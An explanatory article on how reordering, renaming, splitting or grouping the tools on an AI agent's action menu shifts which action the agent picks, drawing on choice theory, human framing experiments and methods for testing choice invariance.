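# How the framing of an action menu steers AI agents' choice of tools and plans

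## How an agent chooses from a list of actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, selects actions for other software to carry out, such as searching a database, changing a booking or running a command. At each step the model chooses from an *action menu*, the list of tools, actions or plans that the surrounding program has put in its context (the text it receives as input). A developer can reorder the options, rename one, split one into three or group several under one heading without changing what the agent is able to do, but these changes often affect its behaviour. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found that changes of this general kind cut a function-calling agent's accuracy by nearly 25% when its training had not included them.

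An agent shows *choice invariance* when it chooses the same underlying action however the menu presents the options. Researchers usually test for this by running many trials and comparing each option's *selection share*, the fraction of trials in which the agent chooses it. Failures of invariance matter commercially because many providers offer interchangeable tools through marketplaces, and Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *BiasBusters* that a systematic preference for one provider would distort competition. Failures also matter for safety because one way to supervise an agent is to decide which actions go on its menu, and whoever decides that also determines, deliberately or not, how the menu presents them.

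### From request to tool call

Take an agent that looks after someone's calendar. It has four tools:

- `search_events`: find events by date or keyword
- `update_event`: change the time, place or guests of an event
- `delete_event`: remove an event
- `ask_user`: put a question to the user before going on

Suppose a user writes "Clear my Friday afternoon." That could mean deleting the events or moving them, and if one of them is a job interview, the agent should ask which the user wants.

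Four tools fit easily into a prompt, but a large collection does not. The ToolBench dataset alone covers more than 16,000 real interfaces, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the usual solution, described by Blankenstein and colleagues, a retrieval step searches the collection for the few tools most relevant to the request, for example by comparing the meaning of the request with that of each description. The program then inserts the details of those tools into the prompt, and the model reasons and picks one.

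Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema, which lists the inputs the tool needs and their types (`delete_event` would need an event identifier). All of this reaches the model as text. A typical prompt from RLHF Book describes the model as a function-calling AI and gives the function signatures between a pair of tags. The model therefore receives each tool as a passage in the prompt, with other text before and after it, and the information about what the tool does is mixed with the wording someone happened to choose.

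The model continues the text with either a tool call or ordinary prose. A tool call contains a tool's name and arguments, and the developer's code executes the action and returns the result, as Modular's *Function calling* explains. The result is added to the context, and the model chooses again. If the model writes prose, it answers, asks a question, refuses or stops without running a tool, which is the *no-call option*. Developers can restrict this option in advance. For example, NVIDIA's *Enum Tool Choice* lists settings that leave the decision to the model, forbid tool calls or require them. Other designs include part of the no-call option in the menu as a tool. The example agent in *Function calling using LLMs* has tools for searching, getting product details and asking the user to clarify. The last does the same job as `ask_user` here.

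### Reading a probability for each tool

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token the network computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *log-odds* between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Under softmax, it equals the difference between their logits, z_i − z_j. If those two logits stay fixed, the odds between the options do not depend on what else is on the list, a property choice theorists call Luce's axiom. But a language model computes every logit from the whole prompt, so adding an entry to the menu can change the logits of the existing ones.

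Tajdini and colleagues compute a probability distribution over tools from the model's token probabilities in one forward pass, a single run of the network over the text. They take the probability of the tokens that open a tool call and the probability that each listed tool's name comes next, then normalise over the listed tools. They count answering without a tool call as one more action.

Suppose the calendar agent starts a tool call with probability 0.9, and within a call it chooses `delete_event` with probability 0.5, `ask_user` with probability 0.3 and each of the other two tools with probability 0.1. The overall probabilities of the four actions are then 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, and the probability of a plain reply is 0.10. The log-odds of deleting over asking are ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51.

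Tool names that span several tokens are harder to score. One method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, which may put an unusual name at a greater disadvantage with each token. SGLang, a system for running language models, by default selects the option with the highest average log-probability per token. SGLang's *Choices methods* warns that this can perform poorly when an option contains many tokens, because the later ones may be easy to predict from the earlier ones. With either method, a tool's score depends partly on how its name is split into tokens.

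The last step turns the probabilities into an action. *Greedy choice* takes the most probable option, so the calendar agent would call `delete_event` every time. *Sampling* draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so deletion would make up about half of its calls. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the four names in the example would have probabilities of 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03; at 2, they would have 0.37, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.17. Nucleus sampling, which Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) lists beside temperature, draws only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. With that total at 0.75, only `delete_event` and `ask_user` could be drawn.

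Greedy choice can hide a menu's influence. A rewrite could lower the log-odds of deleting over asking from 0.51 to 0.05, and the agent would still delete in every trial. One more small drop, to below zero, would then make it ask in every trial. Under sampling, the same shift appears gradually in the selection shares. Blankenstein and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and found that raising the temperature reduced the models' bias modestly by softening their most extreme preferences.

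Many agents also reason in writing before they act, so the probability that they choose a given tool depends on that reasoning. `delete_event` may have a probability of 0.99 after a paragraph concluding that the user wants the events gone, but 0.05 after a different paragraph sampled from the same prompt. The menu can therefore affect the choice twice, first by shaping the reasoning and again when the agent picks a tool. Estimating the agent's overall tendency requires averaging over several sampled responses, as Tajdini and colleagues do when two menus contain different tools. If a model scores the list in a single pass, without written reasoning, the menu can affect the choice only during that scoring.

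### One menu, four rewritings

The calendar menu can change in four ways that leave the agent's real options alone.

| Rewriting | Menu after the change | What has stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered | `delete_event`, `ask_user`, `search_events`, `update_event` | Every name, description and schema, and the code behind each tool |
| Renamed | `search_events`, `update_event`, `clear_event`, `ask_user` | The place, description, schema and code of the renamed tool, and all the other entries |
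| Split | `search_events`, `reschedule_event`, `change_place`, `change_guests`, `delete_event`, `ask_user` | Everything the agent can do to the calendar, and the other three entries |
| Grouped | `search_events`, `edit_calendar` (with an argument set to "update" or "delete"), `ask_user` | The four underlying operations and their effects |

After a reordering or a renaming each option has exactly one counterpart, so choice invariance asks that every selection share stay where it was. *Option splitting*, replacing one option with several that together cover the same ground, calls for a sum: the shares of `reschedule_event`, `change_place` and `change_guests` should add up to the old share of `update_event`. Softmax does nothing to guarantee that. Three entries receive three scores and three slices of the total, and the slices come out right only if the model's scores allow for the overlap.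 (Adding a clone, a duplicate or paraphrase of an existing option, raises the same problem in a purer form.)

Grouping is harder to measure because it moves the choice between updating and deleting from the tool's name to an argument, and the distribution that Tajdini and colleagues measure leaves arguments out. It would show a call to `edit_calendar` but not whether the call updates or deletes an event. A fair test has to include the argument and compare the share of "delete" with the earlier share of `delete_event`.

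Tajdini and colleagues suggest that capable models fail such simple tests because of shortcut learning. If an agent trains on one fixed menu, it can make the same calls and earn the same reward whether it reads the descriptions or relies on a familiar name or position in the list, so training doesn't favour reading the descriptions. The difference appears only when the menu changes. One response is to train agents on several interfaces.

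Other changes to the menu should alter the agent's choice. If the developer removes `delete_event`, the agent has to choose something else whenever it would have chosen that tool. If the developer adds an `archive_event` tool that hides events and lets the user restore them, a sensible agent might well prefer it to deletion. *One Task, Many Interfaces* gives the example of a weather agent whose menu gains a cheaper forecast tool. The agent should switch to the new tool even though the task hasn't changed. The paper also adds "degraded twins" to menus, which the agent should avoid. These are copies of a tool that are described as deprecated or slower, or whose schemas lack an argument the task needs.

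Tajdini and colleagues treat a change as preserving meaning if the tool that solves the task is still available and still solves it. Choice invariance needs a stricter definition, because adding the cheaper forecast tool leaves the old one working but changes the best choice. A test of invariance should therefore use rewrites that neither remove a real option nor add a better one. Stability alone does not make an agent useful, since an agent that called `delete_event` whatever the menu contained would be perfectly stable.

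### Typed decision models

Much of the evidence about split menus comes from a newer kind of system, the *typed decision model*. As Tang and Zheng define it in *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the caller supplies a description of a situation and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options, and the model returns a probability for every option and no free text. The caller may declare new options with each request, which an ordinary classifier does not allow. The model answers several questions about the same situation in one run, each independently of its answers to the others, and the calling program uses the probabilities directly to rank options or to pass doubtful cases to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) uses much the same definition, and excludes fast language models that write short structured answers because they still generate those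 answers token by token.

The best-known example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models, and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev selects from a list in response to a "Choice" question, rates the situation on a rubric for a "Score" question and gives the probability that a statement is true for a "Noul" question. Jev is trained for calibration, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. It can choose the wrong option but cannot return one missing from the list, so Almeida's claim that Jev cannot hallucinate holds only in that narrow sense.

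Builders use these models as routers, components that send a request to the right tool or sub-agent, because an agent makes many small choices and a long generation for each is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists "which action to take next" as one use of the service, which runs up to ten times faster than the same underlying model through the company's general interface. The storage company Box reported route selection about five times faster at equal accuracy, though on only 30 insurance certificates, in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, Dubois (2026) replaced the language model that supervised a car-rental assistant with one Choice question, "which specialist?". The router sent clear requests to the right place but did worse on ambiguous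 ones because it could forward a request to only one sub-agent, and Dubois had to change how the router asked its questions.

A typed model also saves the trouble of estimating a probability by repetition. By Roitman's calculation, pinning down the chance of a "yes" to within ten percentage points takes up to 97 sampled answers from a language model, and to within one point up to 9,604. (A developer with access to token probabilities can avoid this too, at least when the model does not reason first.)

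Systems compute the probabilities in different ways. Among open models, some restrict the softmax to the permitted answer tokens, Laya scores a marker placed at each option, and Open-Jev averages the network's representation over each option's name and definition. Jev's internals are not public. It accepts at most 255 options per question. For long lists, TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure that scores the options independently before making an explicit choice. None of the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed had tested how this procedure affects the ranking.

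Those papers, all from the first nine days after Jev's release, show clear gains in speed and cost, but they do not show that the typed format makes choices more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. When a typed model controlled a sequence of steps, deciding whether to act was substantially harder than choosing among the actions. Because a typed decision model usually writes no reasoning, any effect of the menu on Jev is evidence about picking from a list and may or may not carry over to an agent that deliberates first.

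### Who writes the menu

Several parties often contribute to a single menu. OpenAI distinguishes tools that it provides, third-party tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting services to models), and functions that the developer defines. Developers also reword and group tools as part of ordinary maintenance. When two descriptions overlap and the model picks the wrong tool, Together AI's *Function calling and tool use* advises rewording the descriptions or merging the tools.

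Registries, which collect tools from many servers, and providers who revise their schemas both change menus without the developer's involvement. Retrieval filters shorten the list for each request, so the same agent may have different menus for two users who phrase their requests slightly differently.

Some agents choose from a *curated menu*, one whose contents a developer, operator, filter or overseer has selected. OpenAI's software library has a setting, documented in *Class Response.ToolChoice*, that constrains which tools are available to the model, and in Stately's agent framework the developer lists the events that the model may choose from at a given point. An overseer who removes `delete_event` from the calendar agent's menu restricts what the agent can do, but the order and names of the three remaining tools can also affect what it does about Friday afternoon instead.

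## What choice theory says about rewritten menus

Removing `delete_event` from the calendar agent's menu changes both the set of available actions and the text describing those that remain. Choice theory has a separate condition for each change. *Description invariance*, the general principle behind choice invariance, applies to the text. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) applies to the set of actions and requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. Most of the theoretical problems with rewritten menus start with splitting or duplicating an option, which fits neither condition neatly because it lengthens the list without changing what the agent can do.

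### The same choice, described differently

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, define invariance as the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to give up. Theorists had built models without some of them, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Everyone accepted invariance, and most theorists assumed it without stating it. On this account, two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker would agree on reflection that they are equivalent.

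People still often choose differently when the same options are reworded. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, respondents chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Of the 247 respondents who were told how many patients survive, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who were told how many die. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than clinic patients.

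A second experiment shows that presentation can lead people to a plainly worse result. Each of 150 respondents made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most respondents (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. That pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters displayed the combined outcomes, respondents always chose the better pair.

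Tversky and Kahneman point out that invariance would hold if people converted every version of a problem to one standard form before judging it. Vision does roughly this, which is why a white circle still looks white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light. People don't spontaneously convert problems this way when they choose. For the calendar agent, the standard form would be a list of the operations behind the tools, and the reordered, renamed and grouped menus would all reduce to the same list.

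### Luce's axiom and the two buses

An agent that samples its actions has probabilities rather than a fixed preference, so it needs a probabilistic theory. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied the standard one in 1959. His choice axiom says that narrowing a menu in stages should make no difference:

P(i | S) = P(R | S) × P(i | R)

Here S is the full menu, R is any shorter list from it that includes option i, and P(R | S) is the probability that the choice from S is in R.

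A formula for every menu follows quickly. Take the longest menu under consideration, T, assume that every option on it has some chance of selection, and let v_i stand for P(i | T). For any shorter menu S, the axiom gives P(i | T) = P(S | T) × P(i | S), and P(S | T) is the sum of the v values in S. Rearranging,

P(i | S) = v_i / Σ_{j∈S} v_j

Softmax has this form, with v_i = exp(z_i). IIA follows because dividing P(i | S) by P(j | S) cancels the sums and leaves v_i / v_j, which doesn't depend on the other options in S.

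If the calendar agent obeyed the axiom, an overseer could predict exactly how removing a tool would change its choices. When the agent called a tool, it chose `delete_event` with probability 0.5, `ask_user` with 0.3 and the other two with 0.1 each. Without `delete_event`, the other three tools' probabilities would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because they would divide its share in proportion to their own. This prediction is probably wrong, because an agent that was about to clear the afternoon by deleting events may well turn to the nearest substitute and move them. In that case, `update_event` would gain more than its proportional share.

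The economist Gerard Debreu raised the classic objection to Luce's formula in 1960, with a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Later writers replaced the records with buses. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, so the car and the bus have equal values, say 1 each. The bus company then paints half its fleet blue, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. The formula now has three options of value 1 and gives each a probability of 1/3, so the predicted probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though only the colour of some buses has changed. A sensible prediction would leave the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4.

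In the sensible prediction, though, the odds of the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Luce's rule keeps the odds at 1:1 and so mispredicts the commuter's choices. A rule can therefore satisfy IIA without being invariant to clones. IIA fixes the odds between individual entries, while invariance to clones fixes the combined share of an option and its copies, as well as the share of every other option. No rule can satisfy both when copies split their combined share.

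The same arithmetic applies to tools. Suppose someone adds `remove_event`, an exact copy of `delete_event`, and the agent gives it the same value. The five values are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. The probability that the agent deletes the event with either tool rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the probability that it asks the user falls from 0.3 to 0.2. To hold deletion at 0.5, the model would have to lower the logit of each copy by ln 2, or about 0.69, which a language model could learn to do.

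A greedy agent always takes the single most probable entry. With Luce's values, deletion is most probable both before and after the copying, so the agent still deletes. If the model handles the clone correctly, however, each deletion tool gets 0.25 and `ask_user` keeps its 0.3. The agent then switches from deleting to asking, although the model still gives deletion 0.5 in total. The program can avoid this by adding the copies' probabilities together before it compares the options. The same problem can arise with the rankings that typed decision models return.

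### Counting similar options together

In 1972, Amos Tversky published an answer to the bus problem called *elimination by aspects*. Each option is a set of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this with the remaining options until one is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, since they can't eliminate anything.

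Suppose the car's aspects have a total weight of 1. Each bus's aspects also total 1, with 0.98 for being a bus and 0.02 for its colour, red or blue. Between the car and the red bus alone, each has a probability of 1/2. With all three available, the weights add up to 2.02, because the shared 0.98 counts only once. The commuter drives with probability 1/2.02, or 0.495. The commuter takes the red bus every time the aspect picked is "red" and half the time it is "bus", for a total probability of (0.02 + 0.49)/2.02, or 0.25. As the weight on colour approaches zero, the probabilities approach 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. If the buses shared no aspects, each of the three options would have a probability of 1/3, as in Luce's model.

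Economists who study travel took another route in the 1970s with the *nested logit* model. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a weight:

W_B = (Σ_{j∈B} v_j^(1/λ))^λ

The probability of choosing nest B is W_B divided by the sum of all the nests' weights. Within the nest, option i is chosen with probability v_i^(1/λ) / Σ_{j∈B} v_j^(1/λ). The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the independence of the chooser's unobserved reasons for liking the options in a nest. At λ = 1 the model is Luce's. As λ approaches 0, the options in a nest become perfect substitutes. If a car and n buses are all equally attractive, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + n^λ). Going from one bus to ten cuts this probability from 0.5 to 0.09 under Luce's rule and to 0.24 at λ = 0.5, but leaves it near 0.5 when λ is close to 0.

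| Rule, with both buses running | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Odds of car over red bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Elimination by aspects, colour weight 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| Full invariance to clones | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Nested logit keeps IIA for two options in the same nest and drops it for options in different nests. An intermediate λ can be reasonable. If the second bus ran at different hours, it would be useful, and some commuters would have good reason to leave the car at home. Splitting `update_event` into three tools is different because the agent gains no new ability.

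Both models require someone to decide which options are similar, either by listing their aspects or by grouping them into nests. A language model has to infer this from names and descriptions. It may miss that two tools with different names do the same thing, or treat two tools as duplicates when only one has effects that can be reversed.

### People and regrouped menus

*Partition dependence* is the tendency of choices or probabilities to depend on how options are divided into categories. Much of the research on it began with pensions. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that some American savers follow a "1/n" rule, dividing their contributions evenly among the funds their employer's plan offers. Offered one stock fund and one bond fund, such a saver puts half in stocks. Adding a second, nearly identical stock fund raises this to two thirds. Using experiments and data on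 whole plans, they found that the proportion of savings in stocks depended strongly on the proportion of stock funds on the menu.

The 1/n rule also shows that a chooser can pass one test of invariance and fail another. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation*, prove that someone diversifies naively exactly when their preferences are convex, meaning that they favour mixtures, and permutation invariant, meaning that they don't care which option gets which share. Reordering or renaming the options therefore doesn't affect such a person's allocation, but splitting an option always changes it.

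Records of individual savers suggest a weaker menu effect than Benartzi and Thaler's plan-level data. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, analysed 572,157 participants in more than 600 retirement plans that offered between 4 and 59 funds. Participants typically used three or four funds, however many the plan offered, and fewer than 0.5% put money into all of them. In plans with ten funds or fewer, the share of savings in stocks rose with the share of stock funds on offer, but in larger plans the correlation disappeared. Among 20,268 new participants who used two to five funds, about a third divided their money roughly equally, but they split it across the funds they had chosen rather than the whole menu.

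This is good evidence against a large menu effect in ordinary pension plans. It is weaker evidence about extreme menus, because stock funds made up between 56% and 77% of the list for more than 90% of participants. The correlation in small plans is also hard to interpret, since a short menu may lack the funds a saver wants.

In the pension data, plans with more stock funds offer different options, whereas experiments can change the grouping alone. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, ran six studies in which people divided money among beneficiaries, spread treats over time or picked several items from a menu. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes one in which students scheduled a fixed number of free lunches over an academic year that the researchers divided up in different ways.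 In another, according to Williams (2020), people varied their wine selections across countries when the wines were grouped by country, and across grapes when they were grouped by grape.

Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. In one study in the series, people picked candies of four types from three bowls and tended to spread their choices across the bowls, but other researchers later ran three similar experiments with 300 participants in all and found no such tendency among adults.

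A taste for variety could explain most of these results, but not partition dependence in an agent that picks one tool. The closer human comparison is a single choice, which Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein studied in seven experiments in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. In the first, 299 people chose from menus of six items, three in each of two categories. Each menu listed one category item by item and put the other on a single line, such as "An animal-based charity: your choice of" followed by three names. Participants typed the name of any of the six items in a text box, so both kinds of item took the same effort to choose. Some participants received what they chose. When the menu listed animal charities separately, 85% of participants chose one, compared with 53% when it grouped them. Across four such menus, the average difference was 36 percentage points.

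Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern with gambles for real money. They showed every payoff and probability and changed only the borders drawn around the options. Only 7% of people chose a risky gamble when the three risky ones shared a border, compared with 22% when each had its own. In another experiment, 801 people decided how much of $10 to give a stranger, starting from a list of ranges. When the list divided amounts above $2 more finely, 73% gave at least $2, compared with 54% when it divided amounts below $2 more finely. Across all seven experiments combined, listing a category's options separately raised that category's share from 42% to 70%.

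In a related experiment from 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a smaller effect among medical professionals. Eighty-four primary care providers read seven descriptions of hypothetical patients with respiratory infections and chose treatments from a menu. In cases that didn't call for antibiotics, the menu either listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs, or did the reverse. In cases that did call for them, it grouped either the broad-spectrum or the narrow-spectrum drugs. Providers chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 20.1 points). Expertise may explain the smaller effect, as Fox and colleagues' results suggest, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

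### Why a separate listing attracts choices

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains a similar effect in judgments of probability. It assumes that people attach a degree of support, s, to a description of an event rather than to the event itself. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

This has the same form as Luce's formula, with the important addition that unpacking a description into its parts can increase its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more vivid. Suppose "the user wants to delete the events" has a support of 4 and "the user wants to change them" has 2, so the judged probability of a change is 0.33. If the second description is replaced by "change the time", "change the place" and "change the guests", with supports of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the probability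 rises to 2.8/6.8, or 0.41, even though both lists cover the same possible intentions.

Support theory deals with judged likelihood, so it applies most directly where a system has to give a probability for each option. For choices, there are several other competing explanations. One is that people pay more attention to options listed separately. If so, separate listing should make unpleasant options even less attractive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with household chores and found the opposite. When the menu listed indoor chores individually, 82% of participants chose one, compared with 44% when it grouped them.

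Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood (1999) offer another explanation in *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*. People mostly compare options within a group, and comparison makes each option's drawbacks more noticeable, so grouped options lose appeal. This could well be part of the explanation when options have both good and bad features. Tannenbaum and colleagues doubt that it explains their results with fully described gambles or with gifts to a stranger.

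The researchers themselves suggest that people treat the layout as information. Someone writing a menu will usually give popular items their own lines and lump the rest together, so a separate line suggests popularity. Participants rated a category as 23 percentage points more popular when the menu listed its items separately. To test whether this inference affected choices, the researchers asked some people to estimate each category's popularity before seeing the menu. The effect of the grouping fell from 41 points to 29, so beliefs about popularity account for some of the effect. The remaining 29 points could include other inferences, such as that the menu's author recommends the separate items.

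### When the menu itself is evidence

Responding to a menu may be rational if the menu carries information. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. In one of his examples, a guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent to anyone who doesn't know the norm against taking the last piece. In Sen's other well-known example, someone would happily accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host.

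One reply is that the options were never the same, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. This makes the choices consistent, but if every change in the menu may change what an option is, no pattern of choices could ever count as inconsistent. Sen's answer was to look outside the choices, at the chooser's aims and norms and at what the chooser can learn from the menu.

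Sen's examples add a real option, so they count against IIA more directly than against description invariance. Agents meet similar cases. If the calendar menu gains a tool called `request_manager_approval`, a sensible agent might infer that deletions in this organisation need permission and start asking the user more often. The odds of choosing `delete_event` over `ask_user` would then fall for a good reason, even if the agent never calls the new tool.

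A rewrite that leaves the options unchanged can also be informative, but only through what it reveals about its author. This suggests that researchers can separate reasonable menu dependence from framing by stating in every version of the prompt whatever the menu might convey, including how the author produced the list, what each tool does and which rules apply. If the choices then agree, the original difference came from an inference. Any difference that remains is framing, provided the chooser understood and believed the information. The experiment in which people estimated popularity first is a partial version of this test, because it dealt with only one kind of inference.

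Tannenbaum and colleagues note that following a menu's layout makes sense if the layout reflects what most people prefer, if popular options tend to be better, and if the chooser has nothing more informative to go on. The first condition failed in their experiments because they assigned the groupings at random. It would also fail for the calendar agent if a code generator had automatically split `update_event` into three tools. The third condition fails for the agent because the user's request and the events in the calendar are much better evidence of what to do on Friday than the number of tools for each job. If the prompt says that `remove_event` is an automatic copy of `delete_event` and the agent still asks the user less often than it did without the copy, the agent is responding to the length of the list.

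## How to test whether a menu changed the choice

To test whether a menu affects the calendar agent's choices, a developer can give the agent the same tasks with two versions of the menu and compare what it chooses. The result is hard to interpret unless the developer also knows how much the choices vary when the menu stays the same and whether both menus offer the same actions.

### A paired test

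1. Save a set of tasks, each with everything the agent has in its context just before it chooses, such as the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls.
2. List the real options, such as deleting an event, changing it, asking the user or replying without a tool.
3. Write a second menu that changes one thing, such as the order or a single name.
4. Record which real option each entry on each menu stands for.
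5. Run both menus several times on every task, then run the original menu again the same number of times.
6. Convert every choice to its real option, and check whether the two menus differ by more than the two sets of runs with the original menu.

The conversion in the last step keeps a change of label from counting as a change of choice. For the calendar menus, the tester adds up the parts of the split tool and reads the argument of the grouped one. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, apply the same rule to reordered lists, so an option that moves from third place to first still counts as the same choice. They compare eight presentations of each question (the original order, its reverse and six random orders) with eight requests in the original order, so that both sides have the same number of chances to vary.

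These repeats matter because agents vary a good deal even when the menu stays the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The study scored the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. Similarity averaged 0.87 overall, 0.79 on ambiguous requests and 0.89 on the others, so an ambiguous request like "Clear my Friday afternoon" needs more repeats than most. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), ten identical evaluations of one agent at that setting gave success rates between 19.8% and 25.2%.

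Saving the context before each choice also helps, because one early difference can change everything that follows. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Testing both menus from the same saved context isolates a single choice, but the developer still needs complete runs to learn whether a different choice leads to a different result.

In a test of tool names or descriptions, each version should appear equally often in every position. Testing every order soon takes too many runs, since five tools have 120 orders. Blankenstein and colleagues instead use cyclic rotations, moving the first tool to the end each time, so five menus put every tool in every position once. Rotation mostly keeps the same tools next to each other, so it helps to add a few random orders.

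Timing can distort the comparison too. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually large variation in one model's results and traced it to an unannounced update between runs. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, guard against this by shuffling the calls for all conditions together and stopping if the service returns a different model version. They also repeat the original condition at the end to check for drift.

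### Checking that the options are equivalent

When both menus run the same code, the developer can call the corresponding tools on copies of a test calendar and compare the calendars afterwards. Tools from different providers are harder to match. Blankenstein and colleagues grouped tools with similar descriptions and had GPT-4 repeatedly flag any that could not do the same job as the rest. They then inspected the groups by hand, which left ten groups of five tools. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider. These checks mainly cover what the tools are meant to do. The tools could still differ in speed or reliability, and either difference could justify a preference.

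Whether two tools are equivalent also depends on the request. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) compared two email tools that were identical except that one had an optional field for copying in another recipient. Both could send an ordinary message, but only the tool with the field could send a copy, and all five models chose it when asked to copy someone in. A developer should therefore check that the tools are equivalent for every task in the test.

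Distractors need a similar check, because some may be correct for the task. Rajput and colleagues used a language model to review 300 added options that resembled existing ones. The model flagged four as plausible correct answers, and they estimate that about 15 more may remain among the unreviewed items.

The developer should also confirm that the test can detect a real change. Removing `delete_event` should change the agent's choices on many tasks, so if the results look the same, the test is probably at fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that includes both kinds of check. It compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and also makes comparisons with a known effect.

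### Measuring the change

*Total variation distance* compares two sets of selection shares, P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |P_i − Q_i|

Total variation distance is the share of choices that would have to change for two sets of choices to match. Suppose an agent chooses one of five equivalent tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Under uniform choice, it would choose each tool 20% of the time, so the distance between the two is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4.

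To test choice invariance, the developer should instead compare the rewritten menu with the original. The calendar agent originally deletes with probability 0.45 and asks with probability 0.27. If a rewrite changes both to 0.36 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the distance is ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09. The developer should calculate this distance for each task before averaging, because the pooled shares stay the same if the agent deletes more on one task and correspondingly less on another.

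Sampling noise raises the distance because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. If an agent chooses between two options with equal probability, two batches of 50 trials with the same menu will be about 0.08 apart on average. A distance of 0.09 between batches of that size would be weak evidence of a menu effect.

The *changed-choice rate* is the proportion of tasks on which the agent picks at least two different real options across a set of runs:

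changed-choice rate = tasks with at least two different choices / all tasks

If an agent's choice changes on 70 of 200 tasks across eight menu orders, and on 30 across eight runs with the original order, the rates are 35% and 15%. Reordering accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Both conditions need the same number of runs because more runs give the choice more chances to vary. With the same menu every time, an agent that picks one option with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1 will vary on 18% of tasks over two runs and on 57% over eight.

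When tasks have a correct answer, *retention* measures how many initially correct choices survive every later menu. Song and colleagues define it as

R_t = |C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_t| / |C_1|

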